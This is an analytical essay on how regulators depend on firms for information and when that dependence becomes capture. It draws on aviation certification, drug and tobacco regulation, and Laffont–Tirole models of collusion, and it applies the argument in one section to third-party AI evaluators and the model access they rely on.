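# Information Dependence and Regulatory Capture, from Public Regulators to AI Evaluators

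## What regulators need to know and who holds the information

A regulator is information-dependent when it cannot do its job without data that the firm it examines holds and can withhold, delay or shape. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence steers regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. A regulator can learn nearly everything from a firm and still judge it harshly, but dependence gives the firm a means of influence, and scholars of regulation have long suspected that it makes capture more likely. The problem is old in aviation, medicines, banking and electricity. It has recently appeared in artificial intelligence, where outside organisations test models that belong to the companies they are assessing.

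Aircraft certification shows how this dependence arises. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews the design of each new airliner and issues a "type certificate" if the design meets its standards. The manufacturer does most of the testing. The current rule, *Inspection and tests* in the eCFR (the online text of US federal regulations), requires each applicant to conduct all the inspections and tests needed to determine compliance, and to let the FAA conduct any of its own. A companion rule, reprinted in *Regulatory Compliance Training* (2025 course material from the trade association ARSA), requires the applicant to conduct the flight tests and give the FAA a flight test report. For a large aeroplane, the applicant's test pilot signs that report.

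The FAA explained in the Federal Register (2024) that a system failure that could destroy an aircraft must be less likely than one event in a billion flight hours. Nobody can verify such a low rate by observation, because a thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need more than three centuries to reach a billion hours. The manufacturer has to estimate the rate by analysis. For a flight control system whose software can move the control surfaces without a command from the pilots, the manufacturer's engineers work out how the system can fail, how likely each failure is and how bad the result would be. They submit this analysis as a "system safety assessment", and the FAA decides whether the manufacturer has shown compliance.

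In 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Congress told the FAA to demand more of this material. The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, a notice signed in March 2026, requires applicants to describe any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, and to explain how the autopilot works and how it can fail. Applicants must also disclose every failure they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic, and any poor handling quality that software corrects. The notice is interim guidance, because the FAA was still writing the permanent rule.

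### What a technical regulator needs to know

The FAA's list mostly covers how a product works and how it fails, but regulators need to know more than that. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004), a study of how US agencies get information from industry, starts with the cause of a problem. When Firestone tyres blew out on American roads, the road safety agency had to separate the effects of heat and underinflation from those of the tyre's design and the vehicle's. A regulator must then know what firms could do differently, what it would cost and what else it would change. Requiring air bags saves lives, but it may also raise prices enough to slow the sale of newer, safer cars, and early air bags could injure children.

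Regulators also need to know what the firm does from day to day. Regulators of utilities such as water and electricity routinely collect accounts and operating statistics. For a price review, they may also need the company's projections and its explanations of past management decisions, according to the Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Information in the Regulatory Process*. Without good information, they can let the company earn more than its cost of capital or push it into financial distress.

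Firms hold most of the information regulators need because they produce it in the course of business, when they run tests, receive complaints and operate production lines. Coglianese and colleagues note that tobacco companies knew of the dangers of cigarettes decades before the government did, and that firms usually have an even greater advantage in knowing how a process could change. But firms have a reason not to acquire knowledge they expect to bring pressure for expensive changes, so some of what a regulator needs may not exist anywhere.

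### How regulators get it

The cheapest way for a regulator to get information is to require firms to submit test results before it approves a product. The firm pays for the tests, and the regulator's staff read the results. But the firm also controls what the submission includes. When Eli Lilly applied to sell the drug Oraflex in the United States, it left out deaths overseas. The drug had reportedly caused about fifty deaths in the United States by the time the company pleaded guilty and withdrew it.

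Compulsory reporting reaches firms that are not asking the regulator for anything. The regulator has to know what to request, and it has more trouble spotting a firm that withholds some files than one that sends nothing. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires chemical companies to hand over their studies of toxic substances and can fine them up to $25,000 a day for each violation. When it waived penalties for late filers over a five-year period, companies produced 11,000 old studies that they had never disclosed to the agency. Some companies blamed unclear rules for the omissions.

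Reporting rules can also leave the firm to interpret what it reports. The FAA has long required manufacturers to notify it promptly of listed failures and defects in aircraft in service. According to the Federal Register, the reason the FAA gave in 1969 was that manufacturers have the expertise to judge how serious a failure is.

Inspection gives the regulator more control over what it examines, but it takes staff time and specialist knowledge. The firm still owns the site and can sometimes insist on a warrant. The regulator may also give something up in return for access. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, runs a voluntary programme in which its staff visit a site, review its safety records and interview managers and workers. Firms that qualify are then exempt from regular inspections.

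Delegation saves regulators the most staff time. The FAA authorises outside people and organisations, called designees, to find on its behalf that a design complies with its rules. Nearly every American company that holds a certificate for a large airliner design also holds such an authorisation, so an applicant may send its safety assessment to a unit of its own company.

A regulator that wants full control can do the research itself, but this is usually slow and expensive, and it can fail. In the 1990s David Kessler, head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had the agency's chemists investigate whether cigarette makers were adding nicotine. They tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times, then spent weeks looking for particles of mica that might have carried the nicotine, and found nothing useful. The FDA learned more from patent applications in which the companies boasted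 of ways to control nicotine levels, and from people who had worked in the industry. One informant confirmed that the technology for making nicotine-free tobacco existed.

Regulators spend little to get information from whistleblowers, who risk losing their jobs and may struggle to find work in the same industry. Agencies therefore promise confidentiality, and some forbid reprisals, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. Even so, an agency can't count on a whistleblower coming forward when it needs one.

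Rival firms are the remaining source of information. In the 1970s, makers of aerosol sprays tried to stay united against a ban on chlorofluorocarbons, propellant gases that damage the ozone layer. But S.C. Johnson, which already had a water-based alternative, announced that it would stop using them, showing the government that a ban was feasible.

Coglianese and colleagues describe the choice of whether to talk to the regulator as a game between two firms. If both keep quiet, each gets a payoff of 10. If only one talks, it gets 8 and the silent firm gets 0. If both talk, each gets 6. Neither firm gains by being the first to talk, so the silence can last. But if one firm would get 11 by talking alone, perhaps because the resulting rule would hurt its competitor more, it does better by talking whatever the other firm does. The other firm can see this, so it talks too and gets 4 instead of 0.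 A regulator can try to bring this about by rewarding the first firm to come forward. But a rival talks when a rule would suit it, so the regulator needs to treat its evidence as carefully as anyone else's.

Agencies often lack the legal power to compel answers, and those that have it tend to get narrow answers to the exact question they asked. Coglianese and colleagues think a regulator is far better off with a cooperative source that will answer follow-up questions and supply background. This seems right as practical advice, but it also means that a regulator short of information has reason to stay on good terms with the people who have it.

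### Hidden facts, hidden conduct and evidence

Economists use the term information asymmetry when one party knows things relevant to a decision that the other does not. In *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, Armstrong and Sappington (2005) distinguish hidden information from hidden action. Hidden information consists of facts about the firm's situation, such as its technology or the demand for its product. Hidden action is conduct that the regulator cannot observe, such as how hard managers work to cut costs.

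A small piece of algebra shows why the distinction matters. It comes from the model that Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole built in the 1980s, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) simplifies in its background paper for Tirole's Nobel prize. The firm's cost is

C = β − e

where β is the cost that its technology would impose if nobody made an effort, and e is the saving that managers achieve by effort. The regulator sees C and neither of the other two. Say C is 80. The firm may have good technology and lazy managers (β = 90, e = 10), or poor technology and diligent ones (β = 110, e = 30). The accounts look the same in both cases. Safety evidence has the same ambiguity. A drug application that reports few deaths may describe a safe drug, or it may come from a company that left some deaths out.

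How much a regulator can do about this depends on the kind of evidence it receives. Hard information is evidence that its holder can hide but not forge, such as a verifiable test record, so the main worry is omission. Soft information consists of claims and analyses that the recipient cannot check and the sender can slant, such as a forecast of what a safeguard will cost or an opinion that pilots will react correctly to a warning. It can mislead even when it is complete. Real submissions mix the two. A system safety assessment may use sound laboratory measurements but rely on an engineer's judgement to classify a failure as "major" instead of "catastrophic".

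The regulator works for somebody who usually knows even less than it does. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) model a firm, an agency that supervises it, and a legislature (Congress) that sets the policy. The firm knows its own technology. The agency has the time and expertise to investigate, and with some probability it discovers the truth; otherwise it learns nothing. Congress cannot investigate and relies on the agency's report. The evidence in the model is hard, so an agency that has found the truth can report it or claim to have found nothing, but it cannot invent a finding. Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress serves the public, which they admit is an oversimplification.

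From here on, we call the same three parties the firm, the overseer, and the public or the legislature that acts for it. The overseer may be a government agency or a private evaluator. Information can fail to pass from the firm to the overseer or from the overseer to the public.

### Degrees of dependence

Every regulator relies on firms for something, so it is more useful to ask how far the dependence goes. Three questions help to place a case:

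- Is there another source? The FDA had patents and former employees to turn to. For the failure modes of a new flight control system, the FAA has little beyond the manufacturer and the people who work there.
- Can the overseer check the data? The FAA may repeat a flight test. It would find it much harder to redo every judgement in a safety assessment, and a drug regulator cannot easily spot a death that nobody reported.
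- Can the firm stop the supply? A manufacturer that refuses to give the FAA its test results gets no certificate and cannot sell the aircraft as an airliner. The tobacco companies were in a stronger position, because the FDA had no general power to subpoena them for its rulemaking.

The answers can indicate different degrees of dependence. The FAA has great power to demand information but few sources other than the firm. The FDA of the 1990s had little such power but found other sources. Dependence is deepest where the overseer has no other source, cannot check what it receives, and relies on a firm that can stop providing information without much harm to itself.

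### Third-party AI evaluators

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside a developer (a company that builds AI models) that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety practices. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation as the empirical assessment of what models can do, how safe they are and what risks they carry. For example, evaluators run standard sets of test problems or try to provoke harmful behaviour (red-teaming). What they can find out depends on their model access, meaning what they may use or see. At the lowest level, they use the public product as any customer would. Query access lets them send a model inputs of their choice and study the outputs, while deeper technical access lets them examine the model's internal workings. Access can also extend to unreleased models, internal records and staff. At the highest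 level, an embedded evaluator works inside the developer with some of the access an employee has. One published standard that Adan and colleagues draw on treats open-ended query access as the minimum for credible independent evaluation, and access to internals as the ideal.

Public access leaves large gaps. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, and they can learn very little from a released model's answers about whether staff ran the safety tests they had promised or what they did about a bad result. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists safety practices and pre-release testing among the areas where outsiders lack information. Unless a whistleblower comes forward, an evaluator has almost no source on these matters except the developer, and it can check only as much as its access allows. Developers can also easily withdraw that access.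 They decide who gets it and in what form, usually by contract, and Adan and colleagues point out that researchers who probe models risk losing it. Unlike the FAA, which can refuse a certificate to a manufacturer that will not cooperate, a private evaluator has no certificate to withhold.

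## What counts as capture, and how dependence could lead to it

Scholars have used "capture" to mean several different things, so we need to settle on a definition before we can say whether a firm has captured the overseer that relies on it.

### How the idea changed

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal agency that regulated railroads. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and to become more sympathetic to the railroads as it got older. Scholars have often quoted this letter as evidence of capture, but *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) points out that it only shows what one interested observer predicted.

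In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, the political scientist Bernstein (1955) theorised that regulatory commissions go through a "life cycle" of gestation, youth, maturity and old age. Reiss (2012) summarises the theory in *The Benefits of Capture*. A commission starts out with energy and a coalition of supporters. The coalition then breaks up, and the commission begins to give way to the industry and eventually treats the industry's interests as its own.

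Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, considered this kind of account a hypothesis with no theory behind it. It did not explain why an industry strong enough to take over an agency could not stop the legislature from creating it. Nor did it predict which industry would capture an agency that regulated rivals, as the ICC regulated railroads, truckers and barge lines. The ICC's history also seemed to contradict it, since the railroads had supported the original law and later amendments suited them less. Posner suggested a simpler reason why agencies might get worse with age: the legislature watches a new agency closely, then has less time to monitor it as other problems come up. Weingast (1978) argued that a captured agency can recover if enough voters start to care about the issue again. Bernstein also became more cautious, writing in *The Regulatory Process* (1961) that the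 belief in capture owed some of its credibility to repetition and that scholars had rarely published detailed studies of it.

The economist George Stigler explained capture without the story of decline. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Industries want four things from the state: cash subsidies, barriers to new competitors, policies that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and fixed prices. Cash is often the least attractive because new firms enter the industry and take a share, a problem that barriers to entry avoid. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

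Stigler's explanation was that a firm has a lot at stake in its own regulation, while an ordinary voter has little reason to learn about it. His statistical evidence was weaker. In the early 1930s, states where railroads carried freight over longer distances tended to allow heavier trucks. Stigler thought this was because trucks competed with railroads mainly on short hauls, so railroads with long hauls had less reason to oppose them. But Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, suggest that thinly populated states would have both longer hauls and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger, so the same pattern could appear if every state was only protecting the public.

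### A definition that researchers can test

Carpenter and Moss wanted to stop researchers from inferring capture from results alone. They define capture as an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directing regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's. This definition covers how laws are written as well as how they are enforced. Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, prefers a narrower sense, in which firms subvert an agency. If the legislature had meant to favour the industry, Posner would not call it capture. The wider sense is more useful here because firms can shape the information that reaches legislators as well as agencies. It also extends easily to a private evaluator whose findings the public relies on.

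To prove capture in this sense, an accuser has to show three things:

- what the public interest required, in terms specific enough for somebody to prove them wrong;
- that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- that the industry meant this to happen, and did something effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

A firm's motive to capture its regulator is not enough to show capture, since nearly every regulated firm has one. Nor is it enough that a firm benefits from a rule. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of drug testing, where large firms can afford to prove that a new drug works far more easily than small ones can, even if the requirement is good for patients on balance.

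Some famous cases look weaker under this standard. In 1927 the US radio regulator refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers attributed this to the quiet influence of existing stations, which gained from having fewer competitors. A study by Moss and Decker found no evidence that the stations had applied improper pressure. Moss and Carpenter write in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that the stations had little need to, because every major interest group, including listeners, supported the decision. The Civil Aeronautics Board is probably the best American candidate for capture, but even there Carpenter and Moss think that proof of the airlines' part in its policy is still hard to find. They accept that such a demanding standard may lead researchers to miss real cases, but they think false accusations are far more common.

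Capture also varies in degree. Suppose a regulation brings benefits B and costs K, and capture reduces its value by C. Moss and Carpenter call the capture strong if

B − K − C < η

where η is the smallest net benefit that makes the policy worth having. Otherwise it is weak. Take η as zero, and a safety rule with benefits of 100 and costs of 60. If the industry's influence wipes out 25 of that value, the public still gains 15 and the capture is weak. If it wipes out 50, the public loses 10 and would be better off without the rule. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture rare.

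A weakly captured regulation is worth repairing, while a strongly captured one may deserve abolition. But firms often use their influence to weaken rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Abolishing those rules would give the firms the rest of what they wanted, so it makes more sense to replace the agency or the policy.

### What people mistake for capture

Bribery can be a means of capture, but an agency isn't captured just because one inspector once took money to pass a faulty weld. Firms can also influence policy without paying anyone, through persuasion or a shared outlook. Evidence of capture can be hard to interpret, as it is for the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. Some of its staff took gifts from oil companies and got drunk at their parties. But Christopher Carrigan, in a study summarised by Moss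 and Carpenter, found that voters and elected legislators had also pushed the agency towards the industry by giving it aims that were hard to reconcile.

Honest error can look much like capture from outside. In 2007 it emerged that many Southwest Airlines planes violated a mandatory FAA safety directive and that some had fatigue cracks. An FAA inspector had apparently raised the problem in 2003, but a more senior inspector was close to the airline's management. FAA staff let the planes fly and warned the airline of coming inspections. This looks a good deal like capture, at least of one office. In 2011 part of another Southwest plane's fuselage skin tore open in flight, again because of fatigue cracks. This time, Reiss reports, accident investigators found that the airline had carried out its inspections. The FAA, the airline and the manufacturer had all mistakenly believed that part could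 not fail at that age.

An agency may also have too few staff. Reiss cites one estimate that US government inspectors had about two seconds to look at each poultry carcass. They would miss violations, to the industry's benefit, whether or not anybody had influenced them. This could count as capture if the industry had lobbied to keep the inspection budget small. And some agencies have tasks that nobody could do well. Posner argued in 1974 that price regulators had to work out firms' true costs without the tools to measure them.

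Deference to expertise is harder to classify. Nolan McCarty's work on complex policy, as Moss and Carpenter describe it, shows that a regulator pursuing the public interest may still make decisions that seem to favour the industry, because it needs the industry's specialised knowledge. The public may be better off under those decisions than if the government banned the activity or left it alone. Cooperation between regulators and industry raises a similar problem. Its supporters usually want other groups to take part and the agency to be at least the industry's equal. But Reiss doubts that anyone can reliably measure which side is dominant, and an agency may adopt the industry's view because it heard a good argument.

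### Three hard cases

If a regulator adopts a firm's correct analysis and makes a decision that the public interest required, there was no capture on Carpenter and Moss's definition, even though the firm wanted that decision and worked for it. Hempling, who advises on utility regulation, might disagree. In *Regulatory Capture* (2014), Hempling considers a regulator captured when the identity of the speaker persuades it more than the merits of the argument. Such a regulator could still get the right answer. The worry is fair, but confirming it would require seeing what the regulator does when the firm is wrong, because a single correct decision isn't enough evidence.

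The regulator might make a bad decision because the firm's data were wrong. If the firm believed the data, nobody intended the result, and the decision was an error like the one in 2011. Eli Lilly's application for Oraflex, which left out deaths overseas, is different because the company pleaded guilty over the omission. But one deception is not consistent or repeated influence. Deception would become capture if firms could mislead the regulator repeatedly, even if the regulator had done nothing dishonest.

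The hardest case to classify is a regulator that softens a rule without any contact from the industry. Hempling describes a state utility commission that would not consider replacing an uncooperative electricity company in one of its roles because "we'd all lose our jobs," and calls this capture. Under the stricter definition, whether it was capture depends on what made the commission afraid. If the company had targeted regulators in the past, that could count as the industry's action. If officials imagined the threat, or favoured a softer rule for their own reasons, there was no capture, however much the industry gained, because it did nothing to influence them.

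This does not fully cover dependence. An overseer that fears losing access to a firm's data may yield to the firm before anyone asks it to. The firm's control over the data would then have changed the decision, but an investigator would find no act by the firm to cite as evidence.

### From dependence to capture

The argument that dependence leads to capture has five premises:

1. The overseer needs certain data to do its job.
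2. The firm controls the supply of those data.
3. The firm's interests differ from those that the overseer is supposed to serve.
4. The overseer cannot correct for the slant in what it receives, or fears that the firm will cut off the supply.
5. The overseer's decisions therefore move towards the firm's interests.

All five are plausible, but there is something serious to say against each.

An overseer can sometimes act without the data. A drug regulator can refuse approval until the company shows that its product is safe, so the company bears the consequences when the regulator lacks information. Moss and Carpenter mention American drug regulation as a case where the system generates enough information to overcome the problem of complexity. This approach works only for an overseer with the power to refuse approval, and it helps less once a product is on sale.

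The firm also doesn't fully control the supply of information. The people in a firm don't all want the same thing. Airline pilots, for example, supported schemes for reporting safety problems to the FAA, since pilots are on board when something goes wrong. Whistleblowers and rivals may also provide information, though an overseer can't count on them.

An agency and a firm can have different interests even when both want safety, because they can disagree about how much to spend on it. Bernstein pointed out in 1961 that no firm wants to build an unsafe nuclear reactor or sell an unsafe vaccine. Where safety is the main aim, the agency and the firm may agree on most things, which is a good reason not to assume hostility. But a firm that delays a product for another round of tests bears the cost of the delay, while much of the harm from an accident may fall on other people.

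The objection to the fourth premise is probably the most damaging. An overseer that knows the direction of a firm's bias can correct for it. If a company's estimates of compliance costs have always been twice the true figure, the regulator can halve them. If the company leaves out a test that it would surely have reported had the result been good, the regulator can assume the result was bad. A bias that everybody expects need not change any decision. Bias causes problems when the overseer can't tell how large it is, or doesn't know that anyone ran the test.

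Fear of losing access to a firm's information can also lead to capture, even if the overseer understands the data well. This fear should matter less where the firm needs something from the overseer, as an aircraft manufacturer needs its certificate.

Slanted data are only one influence on a decision. Sam Peltzman extended Stigler's theory to show that a regulator seeking political support will balance the industry's interests against consumers' rather than give the industry everything it wants. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political leadership and public attention affected the enforcement of mine safety rules, in addition to the industry's influence. An overseer can also overreact. After the Southwest affair became public, the FAA grounded large numbers of American Airlines planes, and Reiss thinks it may have gone too far. But a regulator may also depend on firms for more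 than data. In a 1971 passage that Technology Liberation Front reprints, Alfred Kahn, an economist who later chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board, wrote that a commission responsible for a service comes to identify the public's interest with that of the companies it relies on to provide it.

Even if all five premises hold, they establish only that decisions move towards what the firm wants. The firm may be right, so this counts as capture only if it repeatedly takes policy away from the public interest and the firm worked to bring it about. Dependence gives the firm a means of influence and its interests give it a motive, but a firm can control data without using that control to influence anyone. An accuser therefore needs evidence that the firm withheld or slanted information or threatened to stop cooperating, and that this changed the overseer's decision.

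### The case for closeness

Some scholars think that suspicion of close relations between regulators and firms is itself harmful. Reiss argues that firms will share more information with a friendly regulator than with one looking for somebody to punish. Since 1975 the FAA has waived penalties for airlines and their staff when they report safety problems, except in cases such as criminal behaviour. In 2001 it also guaranteed that it would neither use the reports for punishment nor release them under freedom of information law.

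One scholar counted about 900,000 reports from the programmes and found a connection between them and the FAA's safety directives. This counts against the cynical view that the airlines got exactly what they wanted. Fatal accidents have become much rarer since the 1960s, but Reiss does not credit the programmes with this because many other things changed as well.

Closeness may also improve compliance. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, whose work Reiss draws on, model the relationship between firm and agency as a game. Both do better when the firm works towards the purpose of the law and the agency overlooks technical breaches than when the firm evades the law and the agency punishes it. Harsh enforcement can make this cooperation harder to reach, because firms that resent it tend to do only what the inspector demands.

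Firms can warn officials about rules that would not work or would cost far more than intended. They have less reason to mention how rules affect others, such as small competitors or low-income customers.

Cooperation also has a drawback, because a rule that the industry agrees to will probably be weaker. According to one study that Reiss cites, the US Department of Agriculture did nothing about E. coli in meat for over a decade, and then removed most of the effective protections from its new rule after intensive efforts by the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that the conditions that allow cooperation to develop also allow capture. Reiss expects a close relationship to be most useful where the regulator can hardly get the information in any other way. In those cases the regulator will also find it hardest to check what it hears, so a firm that wanted to mislead it would have the best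 chance of succeeding.

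## Capture by hiding what the overseer found

Sometimes an overseer learns the truth about a firm and keeps it from the public. The firm profits from the silence and can give the overseer a share. Laffont and Tirole built their model of a firm, an agency and a legislature to work out when such a deal is profitable and how much preventing it costs the public.

The idea came from a more general paper, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), which studied organisations in which a principal hires a supervisor to watch somebody else work. In one example, a production engineer inspects a sample of a worker's pieces and tells the owner how many are faulty. If the owner can see every payment between the two, a flat wage is enough to get an honest count, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. But if the worker can reward the engineer in secret and the owner can't check the pieces, the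 engineer will report whatever brings the pair the most money, and the owner gains nothing by hiring an engineer. Tirole thought that real workplaces had this problem, and cited the sociologist Crozier's finding that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers. *A note on hierarchies and bureaucracies* (2010) argues that the version Tirole published in 1986 contains an error, but Laffont and Tirole's model of regulation has its own proofs.

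### Why a firm would pay for silence

The firm's cost is again β − e, where β depends on its technology and e is the amount its managers save through effort. Suppose β is 90 for a low-cost firm and 110 for a high-cost one. The firm knows its β, but the legislature doesn't. The legislature reimburses the firm's cost and adds a payment for the managers' effort. Suppose it takes a payment of e²/80 to compensate the managers for an effort of e.

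If the overseer finds nothing, the legislature must offer terms that a high-cost firm would accept. Say it asks for a final cost of 80. A high-cost firm has to save 30, so it needs a payment of 30²/80, or 11.25. A low-cost firm could take the same contract and save only 10, at a cost to its managers of 1.25. It would keep the remaining 10 of the payment as profit. The legislature could offer low-cost firms a separate contract that asks them to save more, but they would turn it down unless it also left them a profit of 10.

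If the overseer proves that costs are low, the legislature can pay for exactly the effort that a low-cost firm makes, which leaves the firm no profit. A low-cost firm therefore gains 10 if the overseer claims to have found nothing. A high-cost firm makes no profit either way, so it has no reason to pay the overseer to stay silent.

In general, the gain from concealment is

G = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δ)

where ψ(e) is what an effort of e costs the managers, e is the effort that the contract asks of a high-cost firm, and Δ is the difference in β between the two technologies (20 in the example).

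### The price of an honest report

The firm has several ways to share this gain. Laffont and Tirole think cash bribes are possible but uncommon. More often, officials hope for a later job with the firm or its lawyers, or they make friends with the people they regulate. A firm can also avoid criticising the agency's management in public, or contribute to the campaigns of politicians who have influence over the agency.

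Most of these favours are inefficient. A bribe could land both sides in court, and an official would usually prefer the price of a dinner to the dinner. Let k be what it costs the firm to give the overseer one unit of benefit. Then the most it can offer for silence is G/k. If R is the extra pay that the overseer gets for handing over proof, the deal fails when

R ≥ G/k

With a gain of 10 and a delivery cost of 1.25, the reward has to be at least 8. A law that raised that cost to 2 by making favours harder to deliver would lower the minimum reward to 5. Rules against gifts can therefore save public money even if they don't stop every gift.

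The reward isn't always worth paying. Armstrong and Sappington show that it is worth paying if the public objects to income for the overseer no more than to profit for the firm. In the example, the public would then pay 8 to recover 10. But the public might count each unit of the firm's profit as only half a loss, perhaps because many shareholders are also taxpayers, while counting each unit paid to the overseer as a full loss. Concealment would then cost the public 5 and preventing it would cost 8, so the public would do better to tolerate capture.

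### Weaker incentives and stricter rules

The legislature can also reduce the gain from concealment. Suppose it asks for a final cost of 88 instead of 80 when the overseer reports nothing. A high-cost firm now has to save 22 and a low-cost firm only 2. The payment for effort falls to 6.05, of which a low-cost firm's managers need 0.05. The gain therefore drops from 10 to 6, and the reward from 8 to 4.8.

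The drawback is that a high-cost firm now spends 8 more on production while its managers save only 5.2 in effort, so society loses 2.8. This loss occurs only when the firm really has high costs and the overseer has no proof of it, so whether the change is worthwhile depends on how likely that is. If two firms in three have low costs, the overseer finds proof half the time, and raising one unit in tax does a third of a unit of damage to the economy, the best target is 88. It would be 80 if nobody could buy the overseer's silence.

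Laffont and Tirole conclude that legislatures may respond to the threat of capture with contracts that weaken firms' incentives to cut costs. In the extreme case, the legislature reimburses whatever the firm spends and pays nothing for effort, so managers have no reason to save money, but the firm has nothing to hide. If the public can do without the product, the legislature can instead refuse to deal with high-cost firms, so that a low-cost firm gains nothing by posing as a high-cost one.

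The same reasoning can explain why agencies follow rigid rules. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, argues that officials whose reports decide little have little to offer anyone trying to capture them. A legislature worried about capture may therefore tell officials to follow fixed rules, even where using their own knowledge would lead to better decisions.

In the basic model the legislature always makes the deal unattractive, so nobody pays a bribe. Laffont and Tirole call attempts at collusion the "tip of the iceberg", because most of the cost lies in the rules meant to prevent them. An investigator using Carpenter and Moss's definition would find no capture here, even though the public pays for rewards and wasteful contracts. The firm also loses, because when the overseer finds nothing, a low-cost firm earns 6 instead of the 10 it would earn under an overseer everyone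 knew to be incorruptible.

This makes the theory hard to test. Weak incentives and rigid rules are common in government, but officials may adopt them for reasons unrelated to capture, such as wanting to treat everyone alike.

### Who gains from a hidden finding

Stigler explained an industry's influence by how much it had at stake and how easily it could organise. Laffont and Tirole add that influence depends on which finding a group wants hidden. The overseer in their model can hide evidence but can't invent it, so it can only help groups that gain when the legislature knows less.

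Suppose a factory pollutes more as it produces more. A legislature unsure of the factory's costs will settle for less output from a high-cost firm than it would if it had proof. Local residents who want less smoke therefore gain if the overseer hides proof that costs are high. Customers want more output, so they want the overseer to report the proof, which it already has reason to do. In the model, customers therefore have no power, however much they care, while residents do.

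The residents would lose this power if the dispute were about how much pollution the firm should clean up at a given level of output. An uninformed legislature would ask for less cleanup, so the residents would want it to know the truth.

Opposing groups may also fail to offset each other's influence. The firm and the residents both benefit from an ignorant legislature, though they want different findings hidden. If the residents become better organised, the legislature may raise the output it asks for when it lacks information, so that the residents gain less from concealment. Cutting the cost of each unit matters more at higher output, so the legislature strengthens the firm's incentives to do so, which increases a low-cost firm's profit. The result holds only if the public can't do without the product, and it leaves out such groups' useful work as watchdogs. Laffont and Tirole acknowledge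 that better-organised consumers could improve matters if they brought in information of their own.

### Can the parties keep their side of the bargain?

The argument relies on hard evidence. If an overseer could forge proof, rewarding proof would encourage forgery, and the overseer could extort money from honest firms. If the evidence is soft, a firm may not need to buy the overseer's silence, because it can supply the analysis itself. Agrell and Gautier (2010) explore this possibility in *A theory of soft capture*.

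Laffont and Tirole also treat the chance of finding proof as fixed by the agency's budget, but in practice an overseer can choose how hard to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to deals in which the overseer is paid to stop monitoring. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the principal can sometimes ignore such deals. When the principal can't, these deals may be harder to detect than deals to hide a finding, because the overseer has no finding to hide.

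A more obvious difficulty is that the bargain is secret. Once the overseer has kept quiet, the firm has what it wanted, and no court will make it pay. Tirole thought that long relationships helped people to enforce such promises. If so, organisations would have a reason to use outside consultants and to move civil servants around, though they would lose some of the cooperation that Reiss values.

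The legislature has to be able to pay for damaging reports, and governments rarely pay officials this way. Tirole argues that this is because performance is often hard to measure, as when a foreign ministry promotes national security, and because an official who earns a bonus for one measurable task will neglect the others. Fining the overseer whenever it found nothing could offset the rewards on average, but it would punish honest overseers for bad luck, and the model assumes that they would refuse to work on such terms.

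Officials therefore work largely for their reputations and future careers. A firm that can offer them a good job has some control over both.

### Jobs as a reward

People call the movement of staff between regulators and the firms they regulate the revolving door. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain how it could make a secret bargain credible. In their model, a firm repeatedly seeks approval for new products, and a different expert examines each one for the agency. Suppose a product would earn the firm 10 but has a one in five chance of being unsafe and doing 30 of harm to other people. The expected harm is 6, which is less than the firm's gain, so the government approves the product unless the expert finds evidence of danger. If the expert hides such evidence, the firm gains 10.

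The firm can't put its promise of a job in writing, but it can hire lenient experts openly, and later experts can see who got the jobs. They can't learn from bribes in the same way, because both sides have to conceal them. If the firm is patient and deals with the agency often, it gains more by keeping its unspoken promises than by breaking them. Protecting whistleblowers achieves little because nobody has to propose a deal that they could report. If asked, the firm can say it hired the expert for their skill, which may be partly true.

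De Chiara and Schwarz would usually not ban such jobs completely, since industry can use the experts' knowledge and the prospect of a good job lets agencies pay lower salaries. They prefer to ban them only for experts who reported no evidence of danger. This can backfire when the firm controls how safe its products are, because it might spend less on safety so that experts find problems more often and it can hire more of those experts.

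Other economists expect the prospect of a job to make officials tougher. In a model by Che, employers can't observe an official's ability directly, but a skilled official can demonstrate it by enforcing the rules aggressively. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2021) contrasts this model with the idea that officials trade favours for jobs. But Tirole, writing about careers in general, says that officials work hard at whatever future employers pay attention to and may neglect the rest.

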